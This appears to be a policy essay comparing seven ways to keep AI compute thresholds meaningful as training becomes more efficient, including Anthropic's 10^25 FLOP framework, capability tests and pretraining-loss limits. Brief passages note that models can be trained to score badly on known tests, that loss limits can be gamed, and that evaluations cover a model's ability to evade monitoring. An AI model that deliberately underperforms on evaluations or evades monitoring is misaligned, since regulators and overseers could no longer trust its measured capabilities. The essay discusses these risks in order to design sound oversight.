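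Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty has larger drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, exposing some confidential information to foreign inspectors and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race towards superintelligence is more dangerous, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. A reader who thinks the danger is smaller, or who mainly fears individual criminals, has much less reason to accept them, since the treaty would do little about a criminal with one server.

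Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but it wouldn't search for existing ones or require a licence for a laptop. If production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level, governments might tax the hardware or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Those chips may still be able to run models, and preventing that would mean inspecting what people do on their own computers, which neither plan proposes.

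## Which changes would make the rules last longer?

Companies, governments and researchers have proposed or tried seven changes to compute-based rules. The most durable would probably be to choose companies by size and then test what their models can do, because a large company couldn't escape such a rule by using better training methods. None of the triggers covers a capable open-weight model already on a home machine. The only proposal that helps in that case is to prepare defences before the capability arrives.

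### A threshold of 10^25 for large developers

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, proposes lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but only for large developers. It would also give governments the power to block risky models, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) reports that the framework would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By 陈's count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently qualify.

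In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks wrote on X the next day that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he added that 10^25 was about a hundred times below the leading models and that rich companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

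Sacks's objection holds for a threshold of 10^25 with no other condition. At the prices used earlier, a run of that size costs about $3.5 million in 2026, which many start-ups can afford. But the framework's size test would exempt nearly all the firms he wants to protect, because few start-ups earn $500 million, and one that has raised $50 million can't spend $1 billion a year on research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the size test, Sacks's objection fails for small firms today.

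The "eventually" part of the objection is harder to answer. A start-up whose AI revenue starts at $20 million and triples every year passes $500 million in the third year. By then it is no longer a small firm, although it may still be far from the frontier. Lawmakers could raise the dollar amounts as the industry grows. Sacks's comparison with 10^27 looks weaker since Anthropic's disclosure, because some frontier models used less than a tenth of that compute.

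With the size test, the compute threshold mostly determines which of a company's models need attention. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP with about a third of 1% of that budget, so nearly every company that meets the size test will have done one. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects this approach to affect his company more than most. He also said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

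陈 is more suspicious of Anthropic's motives and argues that companies already at the frontier can adapt to such rules at the lowest cost, while any newcomer has to build safety teams, outside evaluations and reporting systems all at once. Newcomers do face that cost, but only after they have become large.

### How often would the number have to move?

European and Californian law already provide for updates to these rules. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must assess by 1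 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

How often a threshold has to move depends on how fast training becomes more efficient and how much error the regulator will tolerate:

months between updates = 12 × ln(tolerated error) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute)

A tolerated error of 2 means the threshold may reach twice the compute the chosen capability needs. The last column shows what a threshold of 10^26 would have to become after three years to match the same capability. The second row uses an older estimate, cited in the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months.

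| Yearly fall in compute | Update interval, twofold error | Update interval, tenfold error | 10^26 after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han, small models) | 13 months | 3.6 years | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 2.5-fold (nine-month doubling) | 9 months | 2.5 years | 6 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, average) | 4.6 months | 15 months | 5 × 10^23 |
| 20-fold (Ho and colleagues, from Llama 3.1) | 2.8 months | 9 months | 1 × 10^22 |

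At the sixfold annual rate, yearly updates are too slow to keep the error below a factor of two. Just before each update, a model could have the chosen capability with a sixth of the threshold compute. The regulator could avoid missing such models by setting the threshold six times too low each January, but the law would then cover more models that lack the capability. A three-month EU objection period multiplies the error by another 1.6.

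Repeatedly lowering the threshold also changes who is regulated. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $35 million in 2026. If the threshold falls sixfold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, a run at the threshold costs about $4 million in 2027, $500,000 in 2028 and $59,000 in 2029. By then the law would cover university groups and hobbyists, most of whom would not have the dangerous capability. The threshold has to follow the most efficient developer, so it also covers weaker models from developers who get less from the same compute. If one company's methods are three times as efficient as another's, a threshold low enough to cover the first company's model also covers a model from the second that the first could match with a third of the compute.

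This problem mostly affects a threshold meant to track one capability indefinitely. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced current models needs to move only when those models change, and it may have to go up. For years the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold annually, and a regulator following them would have raised the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure now supports lowering it once, to 10^25, and then monitoring what the leading developers report. The AI Act's reference to the state of the art fits the purpose of identifying the most advanced models better than that of tracking one capability.

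*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports a mechanism for updating the threshold, which it treats only as a filter for further scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks updates are probably not enough. Researchers don't know how much capability a given amount of reinforcement learning, synthetic data or distillation adds, or how these methods affect one another, so nobody can calculate the right new number. A regulator that has another way to designate models below the threshold can reply that a filter only needs to be roughly right.

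Updates also need someone with the authority to make them. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Stronger rules would need a new act of Congress. After the criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language on state laws.

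### A threshold tied to open-weight models

The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of model weights, had a threshold that could rise without new legislation. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. A government gains little by keeping a closed model's weights out of a rival's hands if the rival can download something better.

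Such a rule adjusts automatically to algorithmic progress if it compares capabilities rather than training compute. Kimi K2 was trained with only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so an inefficient closed model could use several times as much compute and still be less capable. Open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks and six to seven months behind on hacking, so the rule would cover each closed model for roughly half a year after it reaches the frontier.

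This rule would lift safety duties that are still useful. A model that can help with an attack is just as dangerous when a second model can do the same, and a developer can still refuse requests and close accounts on its own service after an open-weight rival appears. The rule would also give companies a reason to publish weights, because releasing one strong open model could free all of a developer's weaker closed models from regulation, along with those of every competitor.

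The idea is easier to defend for duties that concern secrecy. Once the public had access to an equivalent model, a government could let a company relax its protection against theft of the weights while still requiring the company to test the model and report incidents. Officials would still have to compare the two models on each dangerous capability separately, because public models lag further behind in hacking than they do in general.

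### Duties that depend on what a model can do

A law could base duties on direct tests of a model's abilities, which would avoid assuming that compute predicts those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that leading developers use their safety frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To measure this, evaluators might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

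A general capability score would be cheaper. Lifland and colleagues recommend that the US government learn to measure frontier models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, plus private benchmarks that are harder to game, and adjust its rules in response to the results. They also suggest limiting which models companies may use to automate AI research. Because capability is hard to define exactly, they use a model's age as a stand-in and would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

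In the long run, Lifland and colleagues prefer a system that drops capability too and caps risk, for example at a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. Independent assessors would judge whether each company stays below the cap. This would reward a company for choosing a safer design, even one that was ten times less efficient. Lifland and colleagues concede that such judgements are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

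The practical objection is that nobody can test a model until someone has built it. Capability scores also depend on the test settings. Longer reasoning alone can raise a model's score by several points, so a legal limit on scores would be meaningless unless it specified how long the model may reason. A company can also train a model to score badly on a known test.

Evaluators can reduce these problems by keeping some tests secret and trying hard to draw out a model's full ability, but only if they are competent and independent. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill introduced in July by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would set standards for evaluators and license them.

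The draft also shows how a rule can use different tests at different stages. Coverage depends on compute and company size, but to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the harm was foreseeable and imminent, and that it would either exceed $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. 陈 notes that no publicly known AI incident has met that standard. Algorithmic progress will not make such a strict test outdated, but the test may never apply in time.

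### Regulating the company

Thresholds based on revenue or research spending have the advantage of not depending on any particular model. A company can't get below them by changing how it trains, so it is still covered if its researchers find a method that needs a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI lists organisation-level rules among its alternatives, partly because they avoid disputes over which operations to count. A company-wide duty can also cover models that the public never sees. The three American states already use the $500 million revenue test, but only to choose among developers that have passed 10^26 operations.

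A research-spending test would cover companies that the revenue test misses, since a well-funded laboratory might spend billions on research for years before it sells anything. Both tests need careful definitions. Google, for example, would have to decide how much of the income from a search engine that uses AI counts as AI revenue. The state laws avoid that question by counting all of a company's revenue, but this would put a large retailer that trained one big model in the more heavily regulated category.

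These tests miss a small company with a dangerous model. None of the five companies on 陈's list is Chinese, although Chinese developers produce most of the leading open-weight models. Some of these developers may be too small to meet the tests, and American law has limited reach over the larger ones. Training DeepSeek's R1 took less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the compute condition would have missed it too.

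Supporters of the size test can answer that new dangerous capabilities usually appear first at the largest companies, so examining those companies properly gives everyone else some warning. To cover the exceptions, lawmakers could let a regulator designate a smaller developer when there is evidence of a dangerous capability, as the European Commission can do for a model.

### Limiting pretraining loss

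In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, measured as the average loss per token. This measure lies between compute and capability.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that the models haven't seen. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the loss is defined in the usual way, these models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability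 of about 50%.

Developers would agree on a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports common limits of this kind. Such a limit could matter soon. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki mentions in about five to six months, compared with around three years at the old pace.

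Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit still applies if a developer finds a way to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the pretraining operations. But the loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what a model gains from it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

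Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but thinks a limit on loss has three drawbacks. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. And a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also raises that incentive and the chance that developers would spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Kaplan wants to combine several measurements, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so for now outsiders can compare only the slopes of their curves.

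The AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, supports the limit on pre-training perplexity but ranks it below other ways of slowing development. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use a deliberately silly example to show how easily someone could cheat. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to assess a company that had honest reasons to change its tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

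Larsen and colleagues worry more about unused progress. While the limit holds, researchers keep finding better algorithms that nobody is allowed to use in a large run. A thief could take them, or the company could use them all at once when the limit ends, and capabilities would then jump nearly to where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

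They support the limit anyway, because a delay is useful unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good, and because an imperfect standard can be amended. A neutral body could solve much of the comparison problem by supplying one test set for all companies. These arguments are persuasive for a voluntary agreement among a few developers who want it to work. In a law that hostile companies will try to evade, using loss as an additional trigger for testing would be safer than using it as the only limit.

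### Using the time before a capability spreads

The last proposal is to leave thresholds unchanged and prepare for capabilities to spread. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that careful development at the frontier could give others time to understand a new capability and build defences before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments plan around that interval.

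If a hacking ability appears in a closed model in January, an open-weight model can be expected to have it by about July or August, based on the lag Epoch AI measured. Small models that fit on a gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025, though this was measured on general benchmarks, not hacking. Defenders therefore have perhaps half a year before people with a server can use the ability privately, and somewhat longer before people with one graphics card can.

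Some defences can be put in place within half a year. Software companies can, for example, deliver published fixes to users faster, which would leave less time for attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders, usually take much longer. That is the main objection to relying on the delay, and there is no good general answer to it. A government would have to lengthen the delay for dangers of that kind. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advanced algorithms to steal.

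Preparation also can't start until somebody knows about the capability, so governments would need to combine this proposal with one of the others to learn which models to examine first.

### The seven proposals in three cases

The first case in the table is a 4-bit copy of a regulated model, made by another firm. The second is a new frontier model from a large company, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the state threshold. The third is a small open-weight model that someone runs at home. It comes from a small developer and has abilities that only the best closed models had a year earlier. The final column shows when a developer can know whether the rule applies to it.

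| Proposal | Compressed copy | Efficient new frontier model | Last year's capability at home | When a developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | Original developer's duties continue; the other firm has none unless it is large too | Covered | Missed | Before training |
| Regular updates | Same as the original, unless its developer falls outside the new definition | Covered if the update comes in time | Missed, unless the number falls so far that it also covers many harmless models | Before training, until the next update |
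| Best open-weight model as the limit | Exempt once an open model is as good | Covered if it beats every open model | Exempt by design | Never for certain, because a rival can publish a better model at any time |
| Measured capability | Covered if someone tests it or the law extends the original's result | Covered | The developer could have duties at release; the user has none | After training |
| Revenue or research spending | Covered only if a large company makes it | Covered | Missed | From its yearly accounts |
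| Pretraining loss | No new limit applies, because there is no new pretraining | Covered if the gain came from pretraining, missed if it came from reinforcement learning | Probably missed | During pretraining |
| Defences before the spread | No duty, but defenders can assume such copies exist | Depends on another rule to identify it | The only proposal that reduces the harm | No new duty |

Compressed copies are the easiest case. Under most of these rules, a copy can inherit the status of its original, and lawmakers could make this explicit. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did so with a category for "covered model derivatives", which included versions modified with only a little extra compute. Such a clause would settle who is responsible for the copies that companies sell, though it wouldn't stop anyone from running a copy at home.

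The proposals differ more in how they treat the efficient frontier model. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it is above the lower threshold, but if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, an equally capable model would need less than 10^25 FLOP after about eleven months. The company-size and capability tests would still apply to that model.

### Which proposals fit together?

Anthropic's framework already combines a lower compute threshold with a test of company size. Adding measured capability would make the combination more durable. Company size would determine who has to keep a safety framework and accept outside evaluators, 10^25 FLOP would determine which models those evaluators look at first, and capability test results would determine which safeguards the company needs. Evaluators with access to the whole company could also identify a model below 10^25 FLOP that seemed unusually strong. Loss would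 be useful before the tests, because a company can use it to forecast a model's strength before reinforcement learning, which gives evaluators time to prepare.

Other pairs of changes conflict. A threshold that follows the best open-weight model rises as capabilities spread, while one that follows a fixed capability falls. A government that has decided to accept the spread and build defences has little reason to keep lowering its threshold towards the amount of compute hobbyists use. It would do better to keep the threshold near the frontier, because the warnings come from frontier models.

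Every addition makes developers less certain about which duties they will face. When a company plans a training run, it knows its revenue and can estimate the compute to within about a third, but it can only forecast the model's loss, and it learns what the model can do only after it has spent the money. If a test result then required months of extra safeguards, the company would have to delay a product it had already paid for. A large company can plan for that risk more easily than a new one, which is another reason to put capability-based duties on large developers first.

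Lawmakers can restore some certainty by announcing changes in advance and applying to each model the threshold in force when its training began. But if compute needs fall sixfold a year, a threshold announced six months ahead will be about 2.4 times too high when it takes effect, so the regulator would have to announce a number 2.4 times lower than the one it would choose for immediate effect.
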